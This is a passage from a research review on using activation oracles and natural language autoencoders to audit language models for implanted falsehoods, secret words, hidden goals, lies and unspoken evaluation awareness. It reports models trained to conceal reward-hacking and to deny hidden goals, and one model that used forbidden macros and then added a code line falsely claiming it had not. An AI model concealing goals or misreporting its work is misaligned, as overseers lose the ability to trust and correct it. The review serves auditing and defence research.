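*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) comes closest. The researchers took 20 models with implanted falsehoods, from four base models and with five different sets of false facts. They ran each altered model and its original on 10,000 texts unrelated to the falsehood, and computed the average difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

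δ = average of (h_altered − h_original)

The subtraction removes much of what the two models have in common, including most of their shared knowledge. The researchers then decoded the resulting difference, δ, with a version of Patchscopes. For a small Gemma model trained on false facts about baking, the most probable words included "Culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science".

This identifies the subject but not the false claim. GPT-5, acting as an auditor, concluded from such results that the Gemma model had been trained on technical cooking instructions, and scored 3 out of 5. The study also included models with secret words or harmful habits. Across all the models, auditors with these readings identified specific details over 30 times better than auditors that could only chat with the models. But the auditors with readings also saw text that the altered models wrote while the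 researchers added δ to their activations, and could question those models directly, so a false detail could have come from the altered model's own words. Subtraction doesn't remove the decoder's knowledge either, so a decoder that learned from δ only that the subject was baking could still supply 350°F itself.

Other studies either don't test implanted falsehoods or don't read activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* applied NLAs to the same kind of difference, but its target models had secret words or had become broadly misaligned. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) uses the same altered models and requires recovering the false facts themselves, not just their subject, but it recovers them from text the models generate. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, researchers asked an oracle whether the target believed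 it was being evaluated or in real use, which is a question about belief but not about a fact the decoder learned in training.

Karvonen and colleagues tried something similar on a single example. They had Qwen3 8B describe the film *Her* and found three errors among 14 details. They then gave an oracle the activations from each detail and asked whether the model was confident that the statement was accurate. The oracle flagged three details, two of which were errors. Asking Qwen follow-up questions directly worked about as well. The oracle is a copy of Qwen, so it could have relied on its own knowledge of the film.

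Two rules of thumb for spotting confabulation would probably fail on implanted falsehoods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust an NLA's claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Bauer and colleagues sample an oracle's answer ten times and keep it only if at least eight samples agree. In tests with secret words, this raised accuracy from 47 to 94 percent, though only 19 percent of the cases passed. Both rules assume that errors vary, but a decoder that overrides the activation would give the same wrong answer every time, the fact it had learned. An implanted falsehood is also often just a detail within a familiar theme, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA usually gets the theme right even when it gets details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, it might name a king whom the text never mentions.

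### Censored facts in Chinese models

The closest experiment with an actual decoder involves facts that the target model suppresses. Open models from Chinese developers often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or make false statements about them. An auditor would like to read the true facts from these models' activations.

These models encode at least some of the facts they deny. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about 12 censored topics and checked their answers against more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model. The Qwen3 models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones. When prompted to classify its own answers as true or false, a censored model did nearly as well as an uncensored one. A censored target therefore resembles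 a model that repeats a falsehood while still representing it as false, but it comes from ordinary development rather than an experiment.

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) applied the published oracles for Qwen3 to three such topics: the persecution of Falun Gong practitioners, the Tiananmen Square protests and the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. For instance, they asked the oracle whether the model was hiding information about organ harvesting. The oracle distinguished sensitive from harmless topics every time, and it named facts that the model had withheld.

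But the oracle is itself a fine-tuned Qwen3 and has learned the same facts. Two comparisons suggest that its answers did not depend on reading the target's knowledge:

- An ordinary copy of Qwen received the conversation as text, without activations, and answered the same questions. It did about as well on most prompts, and on Falun Gong and the Uyghurs it gave more detail about what the target was censoring.
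- The oracle also answered without any activations. On Falun Gong and Tiananmen, it sometimes revealed more than it did with them.

Jakkli and colleagues conclude that the oracle's own knowledge dominated its answers. Three topics are too few to establish that the oracle read nothing from the activations, but the comparisons show that its correct answers aren't evidence of reading. Those answers also aren't evidence that the oracle's knowledge overrode the target's, because both models learned the censored facts and so their knowledge doesn't conflict.

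The oracle answered openly even though it started from a model trained to censor these topics. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that training it to answer varied questions, including questions about hidden information, had partly undone the censorship. This is plausible because Casademunt and colleagues made the Qwen3 models more truthful about the censored topics by fine-tuning them on examples of honesty unrelated to China. However, that fine-tuning directly taught the models to be honest, which an oracle's training does not do.

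The wording of the question may account for part of the effect. The ordinary copy of Qwen, which had no oracle training, also described what the target was leaving out, but it was commenting on another model's answer instead of giving its own. In one of the most effective methods that Casademunt and colleagues tested, Qwen continued a document in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored Chinese AI's answer. Asking an oracle about "the model" may likewise lead it to say things it would leave out of its own answer. To separate the two causes, one could give a copy of Qwen without oracle training the oracle's exact prompt, without activations, and see how much it reveals.

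Oddly, activations also sometimes made the oracle reveal less. They may only have distracted it, or, because they came from a model that was avoiding a subject, they may have passed some of that avoidance on to the oracle. In the second case, the target did influence the oracle, and the oracle's failure to state a fact reflected the target's state better than its correct answers did.

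## Hidden goals and secrets

A decoder can always answer questions about a museum, a cake or Tiananmen Square from its own general knowledge. That knowledge doesn't include which secret word a particular model has learned to hide, so the decoder has little besides the activation to base an answer on. Hidden goals fall somewhere in between. General knowledge doesn't reveal what a particular model's goal might be, but the decoder may be strongly biased toward answering that there isn't one, since most assistants in its training text presumably have no hidden goals.

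### Why the question changes the odds

Suppose that without an activation, a decoder considers 1,000 words, including "moon", equally likely to be the secret. If the activation favours "moon" by 20 to 1 over each of the others, "moon" becomes the most probable answer, and a decoder that writes its most probable word will name it. The probability that "moon" is the secret is still only about 2 percent (20 / 1,019), so an auditor shouldn't trust the answer without further readings.

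If the question is "Does this model have a hidden goal?", the same decoder might start at 95 to 1 for no, the same odds as for Tuesday in the Louvre example. Evidence that favors yes by 20 to 1 is then too weak to change the answer.

Neither prior is fixed. Decoders produce some guesses more often than others, as when the NLAs for one Qwen model kept mentioning "book". In this example, a guess that starts out 30 times as probable as "moon" would beat it. The wording of the question matters too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLAs for Claude Opus 4.6 into question-answering oracles and tested them on cases where the target had deliberately given a poor answer for safety reasons. Simple rewordings, such as changing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", shifted the scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. In a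 case about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle confidently explained that the answer was meant to be a memorable brand name.

### Secret words, user gender and secret rules

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on three kinds of secret-keeping model, which Cywiński and colleagues had built in 2025:

- Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "cloud", but never say it. The word itself did not appear in their training data.
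- Other versions of Gemma answer as if the user were a man, or as if the user were a woman, and deny knowing the user's gender.
- A version of Llama 3.3 70B receives a rule written in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. It follows the rule without mentioning it.

The researchers asked each model for its secret and collected its activations while it gave a harmless reply. They then asked the oracle a single question about all these activations. The competing interpretability methods used pipelines of up to four steps, tuned by hand for each secret.

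The oracle named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best other interpretability method. On the secret rule it scored 59 percent, compared with 52, and it also came first among these methods on gender. The best method that uses no activations had the model write the user's side of the conversation, starting from words like "The secret is". The oracle beat that method on only two of the three secrets.

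The decoder could not have gotten the secret word from its general knowledge or from the prompt. The secret rule is weaker evidence, because the prompt contained the rule in encoded form and the model's reply obeyed it. A decoder that recovered enough of the encoded rule or the reply could have worked out part of the rule itself.

The oracle still missed the secret word in four cases out of five. It had no strong prior for another answer that could explain these errors. The signal may have been faint, as the other tools also did badly. But Karvonen and colleagues found that giving the oracle one activation instead of the whole sequence could improve its score on this task, so some positions evidently held a signal that the oracle failed to pick out from the full sequence. This fits the prediction that extra activations help only if they carry the relevant information. The oracle also rarely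 expresses uncertainty, because it wasn't trained to, so its wrong guesses look just like its right ones.

Bersia and Gaintseva got far better results with Qwen3 8B, where an oracle trained on the unaltered model named the word 94 percent of the time in the clearest setting. The two studies used different models, read them at different moments, and mixed different amounts of ordinary chat into the fine-tuning (90 percent for the Gemma models, none in that Qwen setting), so the gap has no single explanation.

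Some of the activations Bersia and Gaintseva used came from replies that contained hints, and a decoder that recovers a hint can work out the secret from it without reading the secret itself. For this reason, they also forced the models to give neutral replies such as "I understand." The oracle still did well with the models that normally gave hints, but it did worse with models that had learned to refuse all questions about the secret.

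NLA output can also reveal secret words. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, researchers trained separate copies of four open models to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow", producing 12 altered models. The output of NLAs trained on the unaltered models included the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of token positions. On the same text for all three secrets, it included another model's word at no more than 2.8 percent of positions, so an auditor could identify the real secret by how often it recurs. If positions were independent, there would be a 78 to 96 percent chance of finding the word at least once in ten positions chosen at random. The true figure is probably lower because neighbouring positions tend to resemble each other.

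### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

A hidden goal can affect a model's behaviour in many ways, unlike a secret word, which is a single token. The most ambitious test of a decoder on such a goal used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. Its makers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

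Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit this model. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited known biases of reward models, and finding the habits alone did not count. In earlier work, agents needed access to the model's training data to do this reliably.

Agents with an NLA succeeded without any training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and applied the NLA throughout the reply. In some descriptions, the behaviour appeared as an instance of known reward-model biases. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. They didn't help agents that could search only the part containing the invented documents, because those agents quickly found the Oxford study on their own. The NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number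 of odd habits the agents found.

An NLA receives no question, so an expectation that assistants have no hidden aims cannot directly lead it to answer "no". But this NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so it may already have contained information about the Oxford study, although its NLA training texts never mentioned the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLA training drew out this latent knowledge.

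One result suggests that the activations mattered too. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models, while those trained just before the midpoint mentioned both. Earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias near the midpoint and none in later layers. If the NLAs had only been repeating what was in their weights, the choice of layer should have mattered less. Running the same NLA on activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 would test this more directly, since any mention of the Oxford study would then have to come from the NLA itself.

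NLAs have also described an undisclosed motive that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview before its release included a training task that forbade macros (small automated scripts). The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. The model had not written anything about a grader or about misleading one. But someone reading the code might well reach the same conclusion, and so might a decoder that recovered the code from the activations.

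Oracles have been less successful at detecting motives. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on harmful advice about finance, extreme sports or medicine, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They gave an oracle the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, and passed its descriptions to an auditing agent. The agent's average score was 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the training without noticing that something was wrong with the model. An oracle that describes assistants as well behaved by default would produce this result, but only one of the six models misbehaved outside its subject, so there may have been nothing more to find.

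In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, researchers gave an oracle activations from models that had changed an answer to please the user. The models' written reasoning justified the new answer and never mentioned the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this reasoning from honest reasoning. It may have missed the motive, or the activations may not have contained it. Settling this would require another tool that found the motive in the same activations. In a companion test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model had written any of it. The oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was, which shows what an oracle does when it gets little from its input.

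### Denials that may be lies

In October 2026, *Telling FIBS* reported the most detailed test so far of whether an oracle can detect lies about hidden goals. The researchers used eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each trained to pursue a goal and deny it. Seven of these came from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers asked each model about its own goal, where a denial is a lie, and about the other models' goals, where a denial is true. After each denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes."

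An oracle trained on the unaltered model then received the activations from every layer and token, and answered yes or no when asked whether the assistant had responded truthfully. The researchers compared it with a probe trained through each altered model and with the target's own tendency to answer "No" to the added question. For each method and model, they set the threshold so that at most 2 percent of the honest denials raised a false alarm. The table shows the percentage of lies each method caught at these thresholds.

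| What the model does and denies | Oracle | Probe | Target's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends one cloud company to business customers | 99 | 94 | 89 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 92 | 48 | 74 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 88 | 25 | 61 |
| Promotes itself in comparisons | 44 | 17 | 43 |
| Deflects requests that would harm animals | 42 | 50 | 35 |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 31 | 37 | 28 |
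| Praises the work of apparent Anthropic researchers | 13 | 42 | 7 |
| Answers maths questions wrongly in English | 6 | 5 | 6 |

To see whether the oracle's expectations explain its misses, it helps to write the odds calculation with logarithms:

log odds of a lie = π + e

Here π is the oracle's expectation before it reads anything, and e is the evidence in the activations. Suppose e is 2 for a dishonest denial and −2 for an honest one, and π is −5 for both. The totals, π + e, are −3 and −7, so the oracle calls both denials truthful, but the dishonest one still scores higher. An expectation that is the same for every denial shifts all the scores equally, so their order doesn't change.

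The oracle's scores show this pattern. For five of the eight models, lies tended to score below 0.5, the threshold for answering that the assistant had lied, but they still ranked above honest denials more often than not. Even for the maths model, a randomly chosen lie scored higher than a randomly chosen honest denial 80 percent of the time. An auditor who read only the oracle's yes or no would have missed most lies by these five models. A prior toward honesty is a plausible reason, but weak evidence could also produce these scores without much of a prior. Asking the oracle the same question with no activations would measure the prior directly.

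A constant expectation can't explain the table, because the researchers set a separate threshold for each model, which cancels it out. The 6 percent for the maths model must therefore have another cause, most likely a weak signal. The probe and the target's own answer also caught almost none of this model's lies. The researchers suspect that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal unless something in the conversation brings the goal up.

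They tested this by putting an example of each model's hidden behaviour into the previous turn, such as a maths question and the maths model's wrong answer to it. The probe's chance of ranking one of a model's lies above an honest denial rose from 63 to 93 percent. They didn't repeat this test with the oracle, so it is unknown whether the oracle would have improved as much.

For the model that praised Anthropic researchers' work, however, the probe caught 42 percent of the lies and the oracle only 13 percent, so the activations contained a signal that the oracle didn't use well. Here too, the oracle's expectations could explain the result only if they varied with the subject. The lies and the honest denials concerned different goals, and the oracle may have been more likely to label some denials honest than others, whatever the activations contained. It may also have read this signal poorly,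 since its training included no activations from altered models.

Differences in the oracle's expectations could also have inflated its successes. If it tends to label any denial about the user's gender a lie, regardless of the activations, it will score well on the two models that lie about gender. The researchers avoided this problem in one test of their probe by comparing the same denial from two models, only one of which was lying. The probe distinguished the two almost perfectly, but the researchers report no such test for the oracle.

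### Models that recognise a test and don't mention it

Unlike a secret word, a model's belief about whether it is being tested changes from one conversation to the next. A decoder may also make its own assessment of whether a text looks like a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) describes a way to get a known answer for each conversation. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that write the symbol § whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training stopped the model from discussing the symbol or the evaluation in its reasoning. The symbol therefore labeled conversations in which the model thought it was being tested but didn't say so.

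They gave an oracle trained on the unaltered model a single activation from before the symbol appeared and asked, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The table compares the oracle with the best linear probe and the best version of the Jacobian lens. All three read the model just before it began reasoning. Each score is the probability that a conversation with the symbol ranked above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

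| Test set | Oracle | Probe | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The oracle's median of 0.632 overstates its performance, because the researchers tried 18 ways of asking and reading and picked the one that did best on these four sets. With the oracle's adapter switched off, the same method scored 0.362. But the untrained model reached 0.580 when the researchers picked its best method in the same way, so training the oracle added little. The BBH scores are also hard to interpret, because each BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol almost perfectly.

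These scores depend only on the order of the conversations, so a general expectation that models believe they are in real use can't have lowered them. On Triggers, no method did better than guessing, which suggests the signal was missing at that point. Perhaps the model hadn't yet classified the conversation as a test or real use.

On WildChat, the probe and the lens found a signal that the oracle mostly missed. The oracle may have judged for itself which conversations looked like tests. The altered model responded mainly to the format of exam questions and barely to suspicious requests, so a decoder with a broader idea of a test would have ranked the conversations differently. The researchers didn't check this, but they could by giving the oracle's base model the conversations as text and comparing its judgments with the oracle's errors.

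The same question applies to NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of each reply by Claude Opus 4.6 and counted the reply as aware if any description mentioned a test. By this measure, Opus was aware in 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5 percent of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus never mentioned a test in its own words. But the NLA is a copy of Opus, so it could recognise a familiar benchmark itself. Some descriptions named the benchmark.

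The NLA tended to mention tests less often when the prompts were more realistic, but that would happen whether Opus or the NLA recognised the test. The researchers ran a better check by changing Opus's activations on the same evaluations. The NLA mentioned tests more often when they added a direction for evaluation awareness and less often when they subtracted it, so its descriptions depend on more than the prompt. This doesn't establish that Opus suspected a test in any particular conversation where its activations weren't altered.

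### Oracles that learn not to name a secret

Bersia and Gaintseva also investigated why an oracle gets worse at naming a secret after training on a model that keeps it. They trained versions of Qwen3 8B to hide "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book", then trained oracles on their activations. Every oracle started from the same unaltered Qwen and was trained on the same questions and answers. In one setting, the oracle trained on the unaltered model scored 94 percent, one trained on a model with a different secret scored 71 percent, and one trained on a model with the same secret scored 35 percent.

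Training on any secret-keeping model thus lowered the score by 23 points, and training on the matching one lowered it by another 36. The additional drop was specific to the hidden word. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

The information had still reached the oracle. When the target was giving hints, a linear probe on the oracle's own activations at layer 33 identified the secret about 93 percent of the time, almost as often as in an oracle trained on the unaltered model. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. But when Bersia and Gaintseva converted the same activations into a ranking of possible next words, the secret had dropped from between first and third place to between 97th and 8,788th, depending on the word.

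The probe could have learned to recognise the target models instead of their secret words, because each secret belonged to only two models in this test. A second experiment is more convincing. Bersia and Gaintseva switched off the oracle's adapter in a few layers at a time. Switching it off in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the secret word most consistently. Those layers must still have been receiving information that the oracle could use to produce the word.

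This is learned suppression rather than override, because the oracle had no stored answer about which word was secret. The oracles also started with the same parametric knowledge and differed only in the activations used to train them, so that knowledge can't explain the gap between them.

The suppression may come from the oracle's training, although Bersia and Gaintseva didn't test the cause. When an oracle is trained on the "moon" model, the activations it reads contain a trace of "moon" across all kinds of text, but the correct answers are about something else, such as the mood of a film review or the next words of an article. If the trace makes the oracle more likely to write "moon", the correct answer becomes less likely, and training corrects for that. After enough examples, the oracle would learn to ignore the trace.

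The same reasoning could explain why the NLA in the Haiku audit still mentioned the hidden motive, even though it had trained on the altered model's activations. Mentioning the motive can increase an NLA's reward by helping the reconstructor, but only if the motive is more prominent in some activations than in others. If the motive's trace were constant, the reconstructor could learn to add it without the mention. In Haiku, the mentions were concentrated at the token that opens the assistant's reply, so the trace probably varied.

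The finding also qualifies the prediction that training decoders on altered targets would reduce override. That prediction applies only if the correct answers to the training questions depend on the alteration. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles were trained on altered targets with questions unrelated to the alteration, which made the oracles worse. An untested remedy would be to train one oracle on many models with different secrets, asking it to name each model's secret.

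The problem extends beyond secret words to unwanted behaviours. In August 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues reported in *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model* that an oracle trained on a model with an unwanted behaviour becomes unreliable at detecting the same behaviour in other models. An auditor may not have a clean version of the model to train on. As Bersia and Gaintseva point out, someone who suspects a model of hiding something might train an oracle on that very model. A developer could instead train the oracle on an earlier version from the same training run, before the behaviour had fully developed. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), Fornasiere and colleagues tested only models that showed the behaviour fully and left open whether an oracle trained on such an early version could still audit the finished model.

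## How to tell a reading from the decoder's own answer

Many of the ambiguous results would have been clearer if the researchers had asked the decoder the same question again with one thing changed. The table lists four such controls and the explanation each can rule out.

| What changes | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The decoder receives no activations | The question alone was enough to produce the answer |
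| An ordinary copy of the model receives the target's text instead of its activations | The text was enough |
| The activations come from another target that read the same text | The text and the decoder's own knowledge together were enough |
| The activations come from the same tokens, but with the target in a different internal state | Recognising those tokens was enough |

### What the controls can and cannot settle

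If an oracle answers Tuesday both with and without activations, Tuesday is its default answer. That doesn't prove the default overrode the activations, since they may encode Tuesday too. If the oracle answers Thursday only when it receives the activations, they must have contributed something. Sometimes one can calculate the highest score the oracle could get without activations. In the secret-word tests of Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, the oracle's input without activations is the same for all 20 words, so it can't be right more than one time in 20.

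However, an oracle always received activations in training, so leaving them out may change its behaviour in other ways. The Qwen3 oracle, for instance, sometimes revealed more about censored subjects without them. Injecting activations from an unrelated text avoids this problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* used such a control whenever it asked a judge to pick a true statement from a list. With the wrong evidence, scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing, because the wording of some statements gave away the answer.

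The text-only control matters most when the answer appears near the tokens that the decoder reads. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3 32B was about to reverse itself in the middle of a calculation, at words such as "Wait". About 10 percent of the answers were correct and specific. A language model given only the preceding text could produce about half of those. In 15 cases, the researchers then planted a different mistake earlier in the reasoning, leaving the words at the reading point unchanged. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before that point.

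Changing the target is the strongest control. If an oracle gives different answers for two targets that read the same words, neither the words nor the oracle's knowledge can explain the difference. This control also exposes guesses that the oracle tends to repeat, such as the word "book", which kept turning up in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. But a difference between the answers may come from another effect of fine-tuning, such as a new tendency to write about museums. For a fair comparison, the auditor should train the second target on the same number of documents, with the true closing day in place of the false one.

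### The same tokens in different states

Jakkli and colleagues ran a version of the fourth control within a single model. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, in which one version gave Qwen3 32B all the information it needed, such as the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other left some out. They picked 54 fragments of the model's reasoning that could occur in either case, such as "That means we only need to". They then gave the oracle the activations from each fragment twice, once with the fragment following a complete problem and once with it following an incomplete one.

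The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing information, and in 59 percent of the cases where nothing was missing, it reported that something was. It evidently relied on the fragments themselves. It is less clear whether it ignored a difference in the activations or there was no difference to find, and only another tool, such as a probe, could settle that. The layer also matters: according to Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, an oracle for Qwen3.6 27B named 6 percent of secret words from activations halfway through the target model and 41 percent from activations three quarters of the way through.

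A changed answer would also have been ambiguous. Activations carry traces of earlier tokens, so the oracle might have recovered the problem statement from them and detected the gap itself. Comparing two targets rules out text inversion completely only if both read identical text.

An oracle can detect a difference in state that the text doesn't show. Jakkli and colleagues also shifted the target's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate. The target's writing hardly changed, and the oracle detected the shift but a language model reading the text did not. In this case the researchers knew the activations contained the signal because they had added it.

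*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested NLAs using both look-alike texts and a probe. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. The hint sometimes changed the model's answer and sometimes pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of conversation look alike, and only a separate run without the hint shows which is which. Linear probes on the activation before the answer could distinguish them, scoring 0.72 or 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. But none of the NLA descriptions, 465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, mentioned a hint.

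The same experiment shows how a reader's own knowledge can look like information read from the target. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others usually pointed to a right one. A reader that knows the correct answers can therefore score 0.82 on one of the two question sets by guessing that wrong hints were decisive, without any information about the target. Substituting evidence from an unrelated conversation doesn't expose this shortcut, because it also removes the question. The study therefore also compared only cases where the hint was wrong. On these, the methods that had to pick the true account of an answer from the activation or its description each closed at most 8 percent of the gap between their score with unrelated evidence and a perfect score. A linear probe trained to detect decisive hints still scored 0.84 on one set of such cases, so the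 activations contained the information.

### Two targets and two decoders

If the oracle in the Louvre example answers Tuesday for both targets, an auditor still can't tell whether it overrode the activations or correctly read a target that repeats Thursday without believing it. To separate these cases, the auditor has to change the decoder's belief too.

The full design uses two targets and two decoders, all made from copies of the same model. The auditor trains one target on documents that say the Louvre closes on Thursdays and the other on matching documents that say Tuesdays. To make the decoders, the auditor trains one more copy on each set of documents, then trains both copies on identical questions about the activations of one unaltered model. Each decoder then reads each target's activations on the same sentence and answers the same question.

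| Target trained on | Decoder believes | Decoder reads, target believes what it learned | Decoder reads, target only repeats Thursday | Decoder overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Thursday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday | Thursday | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Thursday | Thursday | Thursday | Tuesday | Thursday |

A decoder's answers follow the target when it reads and its own belief when it overrides. Most experiments with implanted facts cover only the third row, where the answer is Tuesday whether the decoder is overriding or the target's belief is shallow. The second and fourth rows distinguish these two explanations.

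Real decoders probably do some of each, so it is better to compare probabilities than written answers. Let P(t, d) be the probability of the answer Thursday when the target learned t and the decoder believes d. Two averages then measure the two influences:

reading = ½ · [P(Thu, Tue) − P(Tue, Tue) + P(Thu, Thu) − P(Tue, Thu)]

prior = ½ · [P(Tue, Thu) − P(Tue, Tue) + P(Thu, Thu) − P(Thu, Tue)]

Suppose the decoder answers "Thursday" with probability 0.02 when both models learned Tuesday, 0.30 when only the target learned Thursday, 0.70 when only the decoder did, and 0.98 when both did. The reading effect is 0.28 and the prior effect is 0.68. If an auditor looked only at the most probable answer, the decoder would match the override column in every row, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it read nothing from the target.

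The design still can't distinguish a decoder that overrides the activations from one that fills a gap in them. If the activations contained only the museum's name, a decoder would also answer with its own belief, so a probe has to confirm that they contained the day too. The auditor should question each decoder without activations to check that it still holds its belief after decoder training. Neither decoder should train on the altered targets' activations, since Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles learned to suppress a secret that way.

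The same four altered models can test hundreds of facts at once, though building them for one museum would be wasteful. Li and colleagues covered two of the four combinations. They used Patchscopes with a decoder trained on the original biographies to read targets trained on either the original or the shuffled ones. A second decoder trained on the shuffled biographies would have completed the design.

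### What an oracle's confidence is worth

An auditor who can't build extra models could try using the oracle's confidence to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp compared five confidence measures on four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each measure and oracle. The table shows the probability that a correct answer received more confidence than a wrong one, so a measure no better than chance scores 0.5.

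| Measure of confidence | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring all 20 candidate words | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Probability of the written answer | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Scoring five labels from "very low" to "very high" | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| A number the oracle writes | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

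Scoring candidates works best. For each of the 20 words, the researchers computed the probability that the oracle would give it as the answer, then scaled the results to add up to one. Accuracy was 53 to 65 percent, up from 22 to 43 percent when the oracles answered freely. Almost all the wrong answers the oracles gave freely were either blank or generic words such as "secret" or "password", which take up probability that the hidden word would otherwise receive. Scoring the list found the right word in a third to a half of these failures. At least nine in ten answers were correct among the half with the highest confidence.

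Without a list, agreement is the most reliable measure. It separates right from wrong answers about as well as the probability of the written answer does, but it is more often close to the actual chance of being right. At the standard sampling temperature, which controls how much the samples vary, agreement differed from that chance by 6 to 18 percentage points on average. The confidence the oracle wrote was off by 56 to 78 points on average. The Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6 oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Scoring fixed labels recovers some information about the oracles' uncertainty that their written numbers don't convey.

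### Why agreement cannot expose a false prior

Agreement measures how likely the oracle is to repeat its most common answer:

agreement ≈ highest P(answer | activations)

When the question is about a secret word, right answers tend to have stronger support than wrong ones, so they recur more often. But a firm false belief can make a wrong answer recur just as reliably.

In the earlier calculation, the activation favours Thursday by 20 to 1, but the oracle's own belief leaves the final odds at 4.75 to 1 for Tuesday. Ignoring the other days, the oracle therefore answers Tuesday 83 percent of the time. Bauer and colleagues' rule, which keeps an answer if at least eight of ten samples agree, would accept Tuesday about three times in four. More samples would only measure the 83 percent more precisely. Calibrating on secret words wouldn't help either, because it would measure how often such agreement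 is right when the oracle has no belief of its own about the answer.

Scoring a list of weekdays has the same weakness. The list guarantees that Thursday is considered, but Tuesday still starts with its advantage. What would expose the prior is a comparison with a baseline. Suppose the unaltered target's activations leave the oracle at 95 to 1 for Tuesday on the same sentence. Then

evidence for Thursday = (odds of Thursday, altered target) / (odds of Thursday, unaltered target) = (1/4.75) / (1/95) = 20

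Even 20 samples might be enough to detect a shift this large, since the oracle would answer "Thursday" three or four times with the altered target and hardly ever with the unaltered one.

### Does rewarding reconstruction keep beliefs out?

Better training might make the decoder less likely to answer from its own knowledge. Training rewards an NLA for writing descriptions that a second model, the reconstructor, can use to rebuild the activation. An invented detail should therefore take up space without improving the reconstruction, and a wrong one should make it worse.

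Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting single claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. False claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones. But the pattern was noisy within individual texts, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". The NLAs made false claims about their input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training.

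The reward does little to make details accurate. As a rough example, suppose the information that the day is Thursday accounts for 1 percent of the variance in the activations. A description that omits the day then loses about one percentage point of variance explained, while the NLAs already leave 20 to 40 percent unexplained. Naming the right day adds so little reward that training can easily fail to teach the NLA to do it.

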